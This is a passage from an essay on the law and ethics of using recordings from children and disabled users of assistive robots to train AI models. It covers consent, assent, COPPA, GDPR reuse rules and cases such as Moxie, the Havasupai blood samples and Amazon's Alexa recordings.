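Companies can object that these rules don't bind them. The HHS rules for children cover research that the department conducts or funds, so a firm that trains models on recordings from ordinary therapy can usually avoid them, as it can the Common Rule. As of 2005, even some federal funders, including the housing department and the Environmental Protection Agency, had not adopted the special protections for children, although they sponsored studies in children's homes.

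Parents may lawfully let a child appear in a television advertisement, which exposes her to far more people than a training dataset would, so a company could ask why training should face a stricter standard. One difference is that a child actor is paid, and California requires employers to set aside part of the money for her. Another is that parents who turn down an advertisement lose only the job, while Ana's parents would receive the company's request at the place where she is learning to walk and might worry that refusing would affect her care.

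The objection is correct about the law in most cases, but it doesn't show that the risk to Ana is smaller when investors pay for the work instead of a federal agency. A provider that wants to use a child patient's recordings should therefore apply the four categories voluntarily, with a reviewer who doesn't report to its product team.

### Lead dust in Baltimore

In a case about research in children's homes, one American court took a stricter position than the federal categories. The Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore had tested how well cheap repairs reduced children's exposure to lead. At the time, 95 percent of the city's private low-income housing contained lead paint. According to the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine, the study had five groups of 25 houses each. Three groups received increasingly thorough repairs, from scraping and repainting up to new windows.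 The two comparison groups were houses where lead had already been removed and houses built after 1980. Researchers measured lead in the homes and in the children's blood.

The mothers of two of the children sued. They argued that the design exposed children to unacceptable risk and that the institute told them too little about the risk and told them too late. One mother said the investigators' examination of her house had given her a false sense of security.

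A trial court ended both cases early, ruling that researchers owed their subjects no legal duty of care. Maryland's highest court reversed that decision in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute* (2001). It held that researchers must protect subjects from unreasonable harm and inform them completely and promptly of hazards. The court sent the cases back for trial without deciding whether the institute had been negligent.

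The court also ruled that parents cannot consent to nontherapeutic research that carries any risk to the child. After universities protested, it explained that it meant "any articulable risk beyond the minimal kind" that every activity involves. This is close to Ramsey's view, and it seems to exclude studies that section 46.406 would allow. The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine disagreed, and thought parents who understand the study could reasonably make such decisions if the risk is acceptable and payment doesn't unduly sway them. Their view is better for research on a child's own condition, because the court's rule would make it harder to develop devices such as gait trainers. Children have already been "therapeutic orphans" once, without treatments that had been properly tested for them.

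The court's criticism of the review board was better founded. The researchers had first presented the study as offering no direct benefit, and the board advised them to reclassify it as one that did, which meant it had to meet less strict criteria. A robot company does something similar if it describes general robot training as part of a child's therapy.

The duty to inform also applies to companies that record children using assistive robots. Parents who know that every session is recorded may assume that somebody is watching over their child. If nobody will review the footage for safety problems, the company should tell them before recording starts. When a labeller does notice a problem, such as a harness rubbing a child's skin, the company should tell the parents that day.

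Maryland later passed a law on human-subjects research, probably as a result of the ruling, according to Relias Media's *Spotlight on Compliance*. The law applies the federal standards to such research in the state regardless of who funds it. A company there can therefore no longer argue that private funding exempts it, though it could still deny that training a robot is research.

### When the child refuses

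Federal rules define assent as a child's affirmative agreement, so a child who merely fails to object has not assented. Review boards decide whether children can assent by considering their age, maturity and psychological state. The boards may let research proceed without assent if a procedure offers an important direct benefit that the child can get only through the research.

A board could therefore let Ana's parents and therapist overrule her if she hates the gait trainer, provided the gait trainer met that condition. The same exception cannot cover footage used to train a warehouse robot, since that footage offers her no benefit. If she says "don't film me," the therapy can continue, but the recording for general training has to stop. The rules also let boards waive assent in some circumstances where they could waive an adult's consent, but a company shouldn't look for a way around a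 seven-year-old's plain refusal.

Chwang, a philosopher who studied what the federal code permits, goes further and argues that society should not allow harmful research on children who have not agreed, just as it should not allow it on adults who have not agreed. His argument does not assume that a child's assent carries the same moral weight as an adult's consent. Applied to robots, it would rule out risky recording of infants and of children who cannot express agreement, even with their parents' permission. That seems too strict for a study of a severe condition that affects only such children, but about right for general training, which can use recordings of other people.

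Ana can understand a good deal. Someone could show her a clip of herself and explain that people she has never met would watch it to teach a robot to carry boxes. Children with cerebral palsy who don't speak may need a picture board or an eye-gaze device to answer. Someone who knows the child should be there, because a stranger might mistake a muscle spasm for a refusal or miss a real one. The therapist shouldn't be the one to ask whether she agrees, since children like to please the adult who praises their steps.

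Some children take part in research willingly. Georgia Tech describes Case Neel, a 13-year-old with cerebral palsy who has taken part in its studies of a knee exoskeleton since third grade. Sensors record his gait, and he gives the engineers detailed advice about which muscles need more help. His mother says he is proud of the work and that it strengthens his walking even without the device. The account comes from the university's own publicity, and his mother and doctor both encourage him, but he has returned for four years and can explain exactly what his data is for. That data serves people with his condition, so his enthusiasm doesn't show that he would want it used in a warehouse.

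In research under sections 46.406 and 46.407, each child who is a ward of the state must have an advocate in addition to a guardian. The advocate must have no other connection to the research, the investigators or the guardian organization. A company that places robots in children's homes could easily adopt the same rule.

### Adults first, and consent at eighteen

The National Commission recommended that, where appropriate, researchers study adults before older children, and older children before infants. The four categories do not include this rule, but many reviewers follow it, and the Belmont Report has a similar order of preference.

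Most general training data can come from adults, who can carry boxes, load dishwashers and consent to being recorded, so a company has no need to start with a child like Ana. For gait trainers, adults with cerebral palsy can help engineers test whether a motor is safe, but their size and long-established ways of walking make them poor substitutes for a growing child.

Parental permission also expires when a child reaches the age of consent. HHS advises that researchers then need the new adult's own consent to continue working with her or with data that identifies her, unless a review board waives it. The same problem arises with the blood spots that hospitals collect from newborns. A manufacturer that records a seven-year-old would have to find her eleven years later to ask for her consent, perhaps after she has moved and changed her surname.

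Many companies will fail to do that, so the default should be to erase the recordings if Ana has not agreed by her eighteenth birthday. Deletion would not change models already trained on them, which is another reason to keep a child's recordings out of general training. Asking earlier and more often would not solve the problem, although it would be worthwhile to talk with Ana again at twelve, when she may feel very differently about videos of her legs.

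### Moxie

Embodied, a California company, sold a small talking robot called Moxie to support the social and emotional development of children aged five to ten. The robot had a camera, microphones and touch sensors that could detect a hug. Embodied's privacy policy of December 2023 required a parent to give consent through an outside verification service before a child could use Moxie.

Embodied handled this data carefully in several respects. Moxie processed video onboard and then deleted it, and Google's speech service transcribed recordings and deleted the audio. But Embodied could keep the transcripts and data about facial expressions for 18 months, stored under a code that, it said, it could not link to a particular child. It used the transcripts to answer the child and to "improve the AI," and it reserved the right to use its data platform to develop new products.

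Parents could withdraw their consent at any time, but the robot would then "become non-operational," because its operation relied on processing audio and video. Embodied's policy of January 2023 contained the same clause. This explanation is only half convincing, because Moxie had to hear a child to hold a conversation but could have answered without anyone keeping the transcript for a year and a half. A parent who objected only to the transcripts being kept had to switch off Moxie altogether. Withdrawal also applied to every child on the account, so a decision about one child's data would take the robot away from siblings too.

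These policies don't show that Embodied trained models for other markets. Making Moxie better at talking to other children is closer to ordinary product improvement, and one could defend it as such. Embodied's mistake was to ask for a single consent to two uses and make the robot depend on it. Children could stop the recording by telling Moxie to go to sleep, but doing so also meant temporarily losing their companion.

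Embodied's *Multi-User or Clinician / Educator Privacy Policy* (2024) covered a version of its robot for clinics and schools. A parent had to consent for each child through an emailed link, and the company also accepted consent from foster parents. The company said that the robot collected no protected health information and that it did not believe HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applied to the company. The policy made clinicians solely responsible for complying with that law. A child in a hospital could therefore talk to the robot without medical privacy rules covering the company's copy of what she said.

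In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing because a funding round had collapsed. Its robot Moxie, which cost about $800, relied on the company's servers, so families learned that it would soon stop talking, and some had to explain this to children who thought of it as a friend. Embodied later released OpenMoxie, software that lets owners with some technical skill run the robot from a home computer. A provider that collects recordings from children should arrange in advance for the robot to keep working if the company fails, and for somebody to delete the recordings, because the company will no longer be there to ask the children for consent when they turn eighteen.

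### Separate consent for AI training under COPPA

The main US law on Moxie's data was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA. It requires commercial online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and tightened the rules in 2025.

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires companies to get a second, separate consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The agency said that disclosure "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. The consent must be freely given and informed, and companies may not use misleading screens to get it. Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply.

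The FTC had also proposed stating in this provision that companies may not make access depend on the second consent. It dropped this language because it believed its position since 1999 already prohibited the practice. Parents should therefore be able to refuse outside AI training and keep the robot. The new rule also counts biometric identifiers, including gait patterns, as personal information, which would matter for Ana if COPPA covered her gait trainer.

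COPPA protects only children under 13, and it may well not apply to a robot in a hospital. Such a robot isn't obviously an online service for children, and COPPA exempts most nonprofit organizations. Its requirement for separate consent also applies only when a company discloses a child's data to others. If Embodied were still in business, it would need that consent to give transcripts to another firm for training. It would probably not need separate consent to send a child's question to OpenAI, as it did, because the child asked for an answer. It also would not need separate consent to improve its own AI with the transcripts. Older parts of the rule still limit what data a company may collect and how long it may keep it, as the FTC's case over children's Alexa recordings showed.

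COPPA penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to Mondaq's *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, so the total can be large for a service with many users. The closest case to assistive robots concerns Apitor, a maker of robot toys. The FTC alleged that its app let another company's software collect children's locations without telling parents or getting their consent, and Apitor agreed in a settlement to comply in future. Disney paid more, $10 million, to settle allegations that included failing to label some of its YouTube videos as made for children. The FTC announced the court's approval of that settlement on 31 December 2025, according to the National Law Review's *Court Approves Disney’s $10 Million FTC Settlement Resolving COPPA Enforcement Action* (2026).

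In August, the Justice Department (2026) announced a $400 million settlement with TikTok, with $300 million due immediately and the rest due when a court entered an order. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused the following month to approve a settlement that would have cancelled an earlier consent decree against the company. None of these cases tested the requirement of separate consent for AI training, so it remains unclear how strictly the FTC will apply it to a robot.

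Retailers have recently acted faster than regulators. On 23 November, a coalition of more than 150 organizations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI chatbot toys for children. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon has since removed products from companies including Miko and Curio, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon says brands need its prior approval and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay says Amazon has missed a few toys and that its plans for future approvals are unclear. A retailer's policy also won't protect a child whose hospital buys a gait trainer directly from the manufacturer.

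## Secondary use of care data for training

Secondary use means using data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. A company makes secondary use of care data if it films a man so that its robot can dress him, then trains a laundry robot on the film two years later. Even if Amazon stops selling a talking toy, the manufacturer still has the toy's recordings and may later find a new use for them.

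The main legal limit on reusing care data for training is purpose limitation, the rule that an organization may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting it. Under the GDPR, a provider that plans general training from the start has to name that purpose specifically before the robot records anything. In 2013 Europe's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. A provider that decides on training later has to assess whether it is compatible with the original purpose, and Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding this.

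### A clip of a man getting dressed

Suppose Marc, who has multiple sclerosis, lives in Lyon with a robot that holds his shirt open each morning and draws the sleeve over an arm he can't lift. A video clip shows his bare chest, his catheter bag and the arm, and force sensors record how the fabric catches at his elbow. The provider stored the clip to adjust how hard the robot pulls. It is now considering using the clip to train a better dressing robot for other people with weak arms, and a robot that folds hotel linen.

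The first factor in Article 6(4) is any link between the purpose for which the data were collected and the new purpose. Dressing other people continues what Marc's robot was doing. Folding linen is technically similar, since cotton snags in both jobs, but the link must be between the purposes, and helping a man dress has very little to do with running a hotel laundry.

The next factor is the context, including the relationship between the person and the organization. The provider filmed Marc half naked in his bedroom because he can't put on a shirt alone. On this point, a recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble refers to what people can reasonably expect. Marc may well expect engineers to study a sleeve that caught, but he would hardly expect them to use the footage for work on bed sheets.

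The nature of the data counts against both proposed uses, because the clip reveals Marc's illness. The possible consequences are more mixed. In the provider's favor, nobody will use a linen-folding model to make decisions about him. But labellers may see him undressed, a leak would humiliate him, and he gets nothing in return. Using the clip to improve how the robot dresses other people might at least lead to an update that makes it pull his own sleeves more gently.

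Finally, the provider can cite safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes. It could also crop the video to the fabric and keep only the gripper forces. This would protect Marc better than replacing his name with a code, but it would not make the two purposes, care and training, any more closely related.

The GDPR does not weight the factors, so two authorities could disagree. The dressing robot probably passes if the provider crops the clips and tells Marc what it is doing, but the linen robot should fail.

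The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if suitable safeguards are in place. The provider might argue that training a model qualifies, and one of the regulation's recitals describes research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. But the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, argued in 2020 that research in this sense aims to increase society's knowledge and well-being and does not primarily serve private interests. A linen-folding model that a company keeps to itself does not fit that description well.

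### Health data, trained models and connected products

Even if it passes the compatibility test, a clip like Marc's must also satisfy Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits the use of health data unless a specific exception applies. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted health data to include data that reveals someone's health only indirectly. One exception covers the provision of health or social care. It may allow the provider to film Marc in order to dress him, but it does not cover using the clip to train a robot to handle hotel linen. A company's "legitimate interest," the legal ground that most AI developers prefer because it needs no consent, is not among the exceptions. Unless a national research law permits the use, the provider needs Marc's explicit consent.

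Companies often cite the December 2024 opinion on AI models from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The Irish authority had asked when a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and whether developers can rely on legitimate interest. The Board answered that a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of identifying people from it, or of extracting their data by querying it, is insignificant. It accepted legitimate interest in principle, provided the interest is lawful, the data is necessary for training, and people's rights do not outweigh the interest. That balance depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

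The Board also warned that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, and that authorities can order a company to erase the model. But the Board expressly did not examine health data and other special categories, or the compatibility test in Article 6(4). For assistive robots, these omissions are at least as important as the warnings. A provider that cites the opinion to justify training on Marc's clip therefore leaves both of his main objections unanswered.

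The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products access the data those products generate and have it sent to someone else. It also requires manufacturers to have a contract with the user before using a product's non-personal data. Motor temperatures from Marc's robot are probably non-personal, while his dressing clip remains under the GDPR. The contract may permit the manufacturer to use the data to develop new products, so the rule does more to require the user's agreement than to limit how the data is used. The "user" is whoever owns or rents the product, so if a hospital leases an exoskeleton, the hospital signs the contract, and the patient wearing it may have no say over the non-personal data. Marc could at least use the Act to have his robot's data sent to a university that studies dressing.

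### What the Digital Omnibus would change

These rules may soon be loosened. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The part on the AI Act is already law, but the part on data protection is not. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the Commission wanted to let companies rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, and to stop counting coded data as personal for anyone who could not re-identify the people in it.

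In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor saw no need for the proposal on AI training, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. In April, the member states explicitly opposed it, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October, they adopted a negotiating position that includes it, which they announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

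KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a proposed article confirming that companies may process personal data to develop and run AI on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent. People would keep their right to object, and companies would still have to weigh their own interests against those of the people concerned. In *AI*, however, the campaign group noyb argues that the text in effect presumes that the company's interest prevails, and calls the result "digital expropriation." The wording KIberblick describes does not go quite that far, but a right to object is weak protection for someone who doesn't know that a company is training on their recordings.

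For health data the exception would be much narrower. An earlier paper from the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed to limit it to "incidental and residual" processing, and the October position keeps this limit. Companies could not deliberately collect health data for training, and would have to delete any they found. Where deletion is technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. This description fits a chatbot developer that picks up a few diagnoses while scraping millions of web pages, but not a company that puts a robot in a disabled man's bedroom, since that company knows that almost every clip will reveal his condition. If it wanted only footage of the sleeve, it could crop the video.

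A new article on pseudonymization may be the change most useful to robot companies. Under it, coded data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify anyone in it. If Marc's provider sent his gripper force data to a partner under a code, the GDPR might not apply to the partner at all, although it would still apply to the provider. However, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow.

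None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position and that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own, which he expects in February. For now, providers have to follow the GDPR as it stands.

### Specific, broad and dynamic consent

If the provider has to ask Marc, it must decide how much to ask for at once. Specific consent covers one described use, such as training a model that folds hotel linen. Marc knows what he is agreeing to, but the provider must ask again for each new project, and by the tenth request he may agree without reading it.

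Under broad consent, people agree to a whole area of future research without knowing the individual studies. UK Biobank, which holds samples and health records from half a million British volunteers, works this way. Critics object that nobody can give informed consent to a study that doesn't exist yet. Defenders answer that participants consent to rules about who may use the data, for what kind of work and under whose supervision, and that they can understand those rules. This defense is persuasive only if the rules actually restrict how the data is used. UK Biobank limits use to health-related research in the public interest and reviews applications for access, whereas the phrase "research and development" in a robot company's terms of service sets no such limits.

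The US Common Rule has allowed broad consent to the storage and later study of identifiable data since its last revision. If someone has refused broad consent, the rule bars review boards from waiving consent to let researchers use the data anyway.

Dynamic consent lets people review new proposals for using their data as they arise, choose among them and change their minds, usually through a website or an app. This suits robot data better than blood samples, because a robot keeps recording and already has a way to reach its user. It also takes effort, and someone who controls a screen with their eyes, or forgets last week's choices, may not want to make a monthly decision about datasets. Companies can exploit that fatigue by treating silence as agreement.

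A combination of broad and specific consent would serve Marc best. He could give broad consent to training robots that help people dress, wash and eat, and receive a notice whenever a new project begins. A project on hotel linen would fall outside that consent, so the provider would have to ask him about it specifically and leave his clips out if he didn't reply.

### Four disputes over reuse

In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University took blood from more than 200 members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon that had a very high rate of diabetes and wanted help with it. The consent form was broader and mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders," but many who signed it spoke English as a second language. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's account of its origins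 in the canyon. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this in 2003 when she attended a student's doctoral presentation at the university. The tribe banished the university's researchers from its land and sued, as did some of its members. In 2010 the university settled, paying $700,000 to 41 people and returning the remaining blood.

The geneticist who led the work maintained that she had acted ethically and had consent. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the consent form was adequate, so the case is poor evidence of what the law requires. It is much better evidence that people who sign a broadly worded form may believe they agreed to something narrower.

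Texas, like other states, tests newborns for serious diseases using a few drops of blood from the heel. From 2002 it kept the leftover blood spots indefinitely and made some available for research without telling parents or asking for their consent. Five parents sued in 2009, and the state agreed to destroy about five million samples. Soon afterwards the *Texas Tribune* revealed that officials had also given around 800 spots, without names, to a US military laboratory that was building a forensic DNA database. The legislature later required parents' consent before the state could keep spots for research.

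Few parents would have objected to research on childhood disease, and those five million blood spots might have been valuable for it. The state lost them because it had not asked parents for permission and had shared spots with a recipient that parents would never have associated with a heel prick. A robot company that sends clips of disabled children to a defense contractor without disclosing it risks losing the trust and data it needs to build better gait trainers.

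In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. *New Scientist* published the agreement in 2016, and privacy campaigners objected to its scale. The trust argued that patients had implicitly consented because the app served their direct care. The National Data Guardian, England's adviser on patient confidentiality, rejected this argument for the testing phase, when most of the patients had no kidney injury and the app was not yet being used to treat anyone. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law and required it to change its practices, but did not fine it. A former patient later sued on behalf of everyone affected. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let the claim proceed, mainly because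 the patients' circumstances varied too much to be treated together.

DeepMind said it did not use the records to train AI, and Streams ran on a standard National Health Service formula, so the case is relevant for how the trust used the phrase "direct care" rather than for secret model training. The trust applied the phrase to work that did nothing for most of the people in the data, and assistive robot companies may do the same with the equally convenient "improving your robot."

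The American case over children's Alexa recordings is the closest of the four to robot training. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings indefinitely, and of keeping transcripts after parents had asked for deletion. According to the complaint, Amazon had a motive to keep them because children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them. Likewise, people with a tremor or an arm that won't lift move differently from others, so recordings of them are valuable for training assistive robots. Amazon disputed the allegations but paid $25 million and agreed not to create or improve its models with recordings that people had asked it to delete.

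That order did not require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained. But in a case announced the same day, the FTC required Ring, Amazon's home camera company, to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Ring had let employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used some of them to train algorithms. A robot maker therefore can't assume that it may keep a model after deleting the clips used to train it.

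### VizWiz and Be My Eyes

Disabled people's requests for help have become training data before, with far less conflict. VizWiz began in 2011 as an iPhone app built by university researchers. A blind person took a photograph and asked a question aloud, such as what was in a can, and a paid online worker or another sighted person answered. Over four years, about 11,000 people asked 72,205 questions. About two thirds of the questions came from users who had agreed to share them, and the researchers used these to build a public dataset. They transcribed the questions to keep the original voices private and removed images that showed private information. The dataset, published in 2018, contains more than 31,000 questions, and developers still use it to test whether AI can answer the questions blind people actually ask.

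The researchers respected refusals and had the data checked by hand before releasing it, and their purpose was clearly to get blind people better answers. Even so, users often had to reveal private information to get help. The team later collected 5,537 of the pictures that contained private content, such as faces and prescription labels, and masked that content before sharing them. Among the pictures that came with a question, 62 percent of the questions were about the private content. A blind person photographs her pill bottle because she needs to read it, so telling users to keep sensitive things out of view, as iRobot told its testers, would have made the app useless to her.

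Be My Eyes, which connects blind people with sighted volunteers by live video, announced in October 2024 that it would provide Microsoft with video data to make AI models better at describing the world for blind people. It said that it would remove account details and other personal information before sharing the data, and that users could opt out. The aim is good, and general image models do work worse for disabled people. But an opt-out enrols everyone who misses the announcement. A user who called a volunteer to find a dropped key had no reason to expect that Microsoft would receive the video, which also records the volunteer and anyone else in the room. Be My Eyes could have asked users for permission, as VizWiz's researchers did. They used only what people had agreed to share and still obtained a dataset large enough to be useful.

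### Which flows of data people expect

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it, not that it stays secret. The same video can therefore be acceptable in one setting and a betrayal in another. Nissenbaum describes a flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. Marc's clip goes from his robot to the provider's engineers on the understanding that they will use it to help him dress. If it then goes to a linen company to use for any lawful purpose, the recipient and the terms have changed, even though the clip is identical.

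Nissenbaum accepts that a new flow of information can be justified despite existing norms if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did, as when a hospital begins to share scans with a distant specialist. This helps the case for using Marc's clips to train dressing robots, but not robots that handle linen. The theory is harder to apply where norms have not yet formed, and few people have lived with a robot long enough to develop them. Surveys and interviews can at least show what people expect.

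The largest of these studies comes from Japan. In Healthcare in Europe's *Are we ready for robot caregivers?*, researchers at Chiba University describe a survey about home-care robots with 4,890 participants, including older adults, relatives, care staff and robot developers. The results are based on responses from only 1,122 potential users and 83 developers. About 80 percent of the potential users were willing to share information such as vital signs and voice data with health professionals for research, but only 40 to 50 percent would share it with robotics companies. The study appeared online in September 2025, according to Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*.

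Contextual integrity predicts this gap, since only the recipient changed. Selection bias in who answers surveys about robots is unlikely to explain it, because the same people gave both answers. The gap is a problem for opt-out schemes, because if a company shares everyone's data by default, at least half of its users may be people who would have said no. The question covered voices and vital signs, but not video of someone getting dressed or the training of robots for another industry. Support for either would probably be lower.

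Smaller studies suggest reasons for such answers. Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025), in *Is it always watching?*, interviewed 19 American adults about a social robot for the home. So that participants would take the robot seriously, the researchers told them a company was developing it, and later revealed that this was untrue. Participants accepted data collection more readily when it personalized the robot or helped it work. For robots used by children, they wanted complete control and preferred the robot to ask permission each time it used a child's data. They also expected US health privacy law to cover a robot used for medical purposes, which it generally does not. No participant mentioned that an AI model can memorize personal details during training and reveal them to someone else.

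One participant found it "terrifying" how much technology companies know about her, but considered it "part of the social contract." The chief executive of 1X used the same phrase to describe his customers' side of the bargain. A survey would record both as willing, although he meant an agreement and she sounds more resigned.

*Who Owns the Robot?* (Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) reports discussions about robots that coach users in mental well-being. The 22 participants were six visitors to a science festival, twelve attendees at a conference for women in computer science, and four academics in the history and philosophy of science. The academics would not use such a robot if their employer had access to the data, and feared having to "perform a type of wellness". They thought a robot owned by a health provider might be different. Participants often spoke of owning the robot when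 they meant owning its data, which Axelsson and colleagues take as a sign that people may not understand what they are consenting to. Someone who has bought a robot outright may well assume that they also own its recordings.

In both studies, people imagined a robot in their lives. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) visited a care home where a planned robot would remind residents of therapy appointments and guide them there. They held interviews and two focus groups with five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. Interviewees chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks. Privacy mattered, but so did safety, trust, care and autonomy, and these values sometimes conflicted.

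Zhong and Schmiedel also describe an earlier study that asked caregivers and medical staff to consider a hypothetical case in which an older person asks a robot to stop filming in the bathroom, where its camera watches for falls. Medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity and wanted to respect the request, whereas caregivers thought that watching was part of their duty. Their answers informed the design of software that analyzes joint movement without storing the camera images. A provider that asks only carers about recording in the bathroom may therefore get a different answer from the one the older person would give.

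Developers' assumptions matter as much as users' wishes, because developers decide which choices users get. For *Balancing personalization and privacy*, Mannheim, Edan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers and researchers who work on social robots for older people. The interviewees named 41 types of data that such robots use and described the robots as capable of "collecting everything." They treated data protection as all or nothing. Older users could accept or decline the robot's data handling as a whole, but had no part in deciding how it worked. Yet the interviewees thought that control and transparency were essential to a good robot. If 80 percent of people would share data with a health researcher and fewer than half would share it with a company, most of them can't express what they want through a single yes-or-no switch.

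### What stated willingness can show

People's stated willingness to share data is good evidence about what a provider's defaults should be. If most people distinguish between two recipients, the provider should ask about each separately. Stated willingness is also some evidence of what users expect, which the GDPR and contextual integrity both take into account. But it can't replace any particular person's consent, so finding that 80 percent of people like Marc would share a clip doesn't give anyone permission to share his.

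People may also answer questions about robots differently once they have met a real one. *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* cites a review of workplace robots which found that studies using actual robots reported positive attitudes more often than studies using hypothetical ones. Surveys about hypothetical robots may therefore underestimate how much people will like the help. They do not necessarily underestimate willingness to share data, since a user can become fond of a robot without learning where its recordings go.

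Willingness may also reflect how little privacy someone has left. *A Telemedicine Robot System for Assisted and Independent Living* reports a trial in which 73 percent of participants were willing to use a robot in everyday life and 80 percent of caregivers liked the idea of monitoring older people remotely. The older people had few concerns about privacy, which the paper attributes to their living in a nursing home "where they are constantly being monitored." It would be wrong to treat this as a reason to record them more. They may really not mind, but a provider should find out by offering them some privacy first.

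Even an accurate survey of current users would not show what they would think of a product that does not exist yet. The Havasupai would presumably have said in a 1990 survey that they supported medical research, but they later objected to some of the studies done with their blood samples.

### Whether anonymized reuse can wrong anyone

Companies respond to most of these difficulties by saying that they will remove everything that identifies Marc, and that nobody can then object. US health privacy law largely accepts this answer and lets hospitals share de-identified records for any purpose without asking the patients. The GDPR also does not apply to anonymous data. It is often technically impossible to make video and movement data truly anonymous. If it could be done perfectly, the argument would be that reuse wrongs a person only by harming or exposing him, and that anonymized reuse does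 neither.

Training on anonymous data can still harm Marc as a member of a group. A company might train a model on anonymous dressing clips from people with multiple sclerosis and discover that a certain hesitation at the sleeve predicts decline over the next year. An insurer or employer who buys the model could then apply it to anyone who hesitates in the same way. Marc may lose his insurance because of a pattern his own clip helped reveal, and so may a woman with the same illness who never owned a robot.

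Her case shows that individual consent is the wrong remedy for this kind of harm. If Marc had refused, the model would have been almost as accurate, and she had no request to refuse. A limit on how anyone may use the model would protect them both. For instance, a contract could forbid its use in insurance and hiring and bind later buyers to the same terms.

Reuse can also wrong people by turning their contribution against their own purposes. The Havasupai objected to the migration research partly because researchers had taken blood that the tribe gave for the sake of its health and used it to argue against the tribe's account of who it was. Removing names from the samples would not have met that objection. Robot recordings could cause similar offence. Many autistic adults reject therapies meant to make them appear less autistic, and some would be appalled to learn that clips of their childhood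 sessions, even anonymised, had trained a robot to correct other children's hand movements. A pacifist might likewise object if their recordings were used to train a bomb-handling robot.

Somebody will dislike almost any project, so if offence were enough to stop one, a handful of people could block research that saves lives. Where the provider can still reach users, it can avoid this problem by letting each of them withhold only their own data. If Marc refuses, the company removes his clips from the linen dataset and the project continues. Asking him takes only a message. The case against allowing refusals is much stronger for something like a cancer registry, where missing patients distort the results and everyone benefits from what doctors learn. Some people argue that patients have a duty to contribute to such work, but Marc has no comparable duty to contribute to a private linen-folding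 model.

Members of a community also disagree with each other. Some autistic adults, and many parents, want the therapy that others reject. The Havasupai had a tribal council that could speak for them and expel the researchers, whereas people who use the same model of robot have usually never met. A provider could invite users and disability organizations onto a committee that reviews new uses and publishes its decisions, but the committee's approval would not entitle the provider to use recordings of someone who had refused. The provider has to ask users before it anonymizes the recordings, because afterwards it will no longer know whose they are.

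## Data minimization for robots that see and touch

If Marc agrees to let his provider train dressing robots on his clips, the provider still has to decide how much of his morning to record. Data minimization means collecting, keeping and sharing no more data than the stated purpose requires. It limits the provider even when a user has consented, so it matters most for people who can't easily refuse.

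### Necessary for what?

The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose for which it is processed. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) explains that an organization should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means, and may not collect as much as possible in case it proves useful later. A recording therefore meets this standard if the robot would do its stated job noticeably worse without it and a less intrusive source could not make up the difference.

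How much data minimization excludes depends on how the provider states its purpose. Suppose it wants its robots to drop half as many cups when they hand water to people with tremors. When a woman's cup falls, the provider needs the gripper forces and the positions of the robot's arm and her fingers for a few seconds around the handover, but not her face, her husband's remarks or the rest of the kitchen. If the purpose is "to train a general household model," however, her face could help the robot learn when someone is ready to take a cup, the remarks could help it follow speech, and the kitchen could serve as another example of a home. Almost every frame is useful for that purpose, so data minimization would exclude almost nothing.

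*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024), which draws on six data protection laws, comes close to this reading when it defines "purpose" as training models to achieve optimal performance. But it also asks developers to define their performance measure clearly, and a provider can narrow the purpose when doing so. The provider should name the task, the people the robot will help, and the performance level at which data collection will stop.

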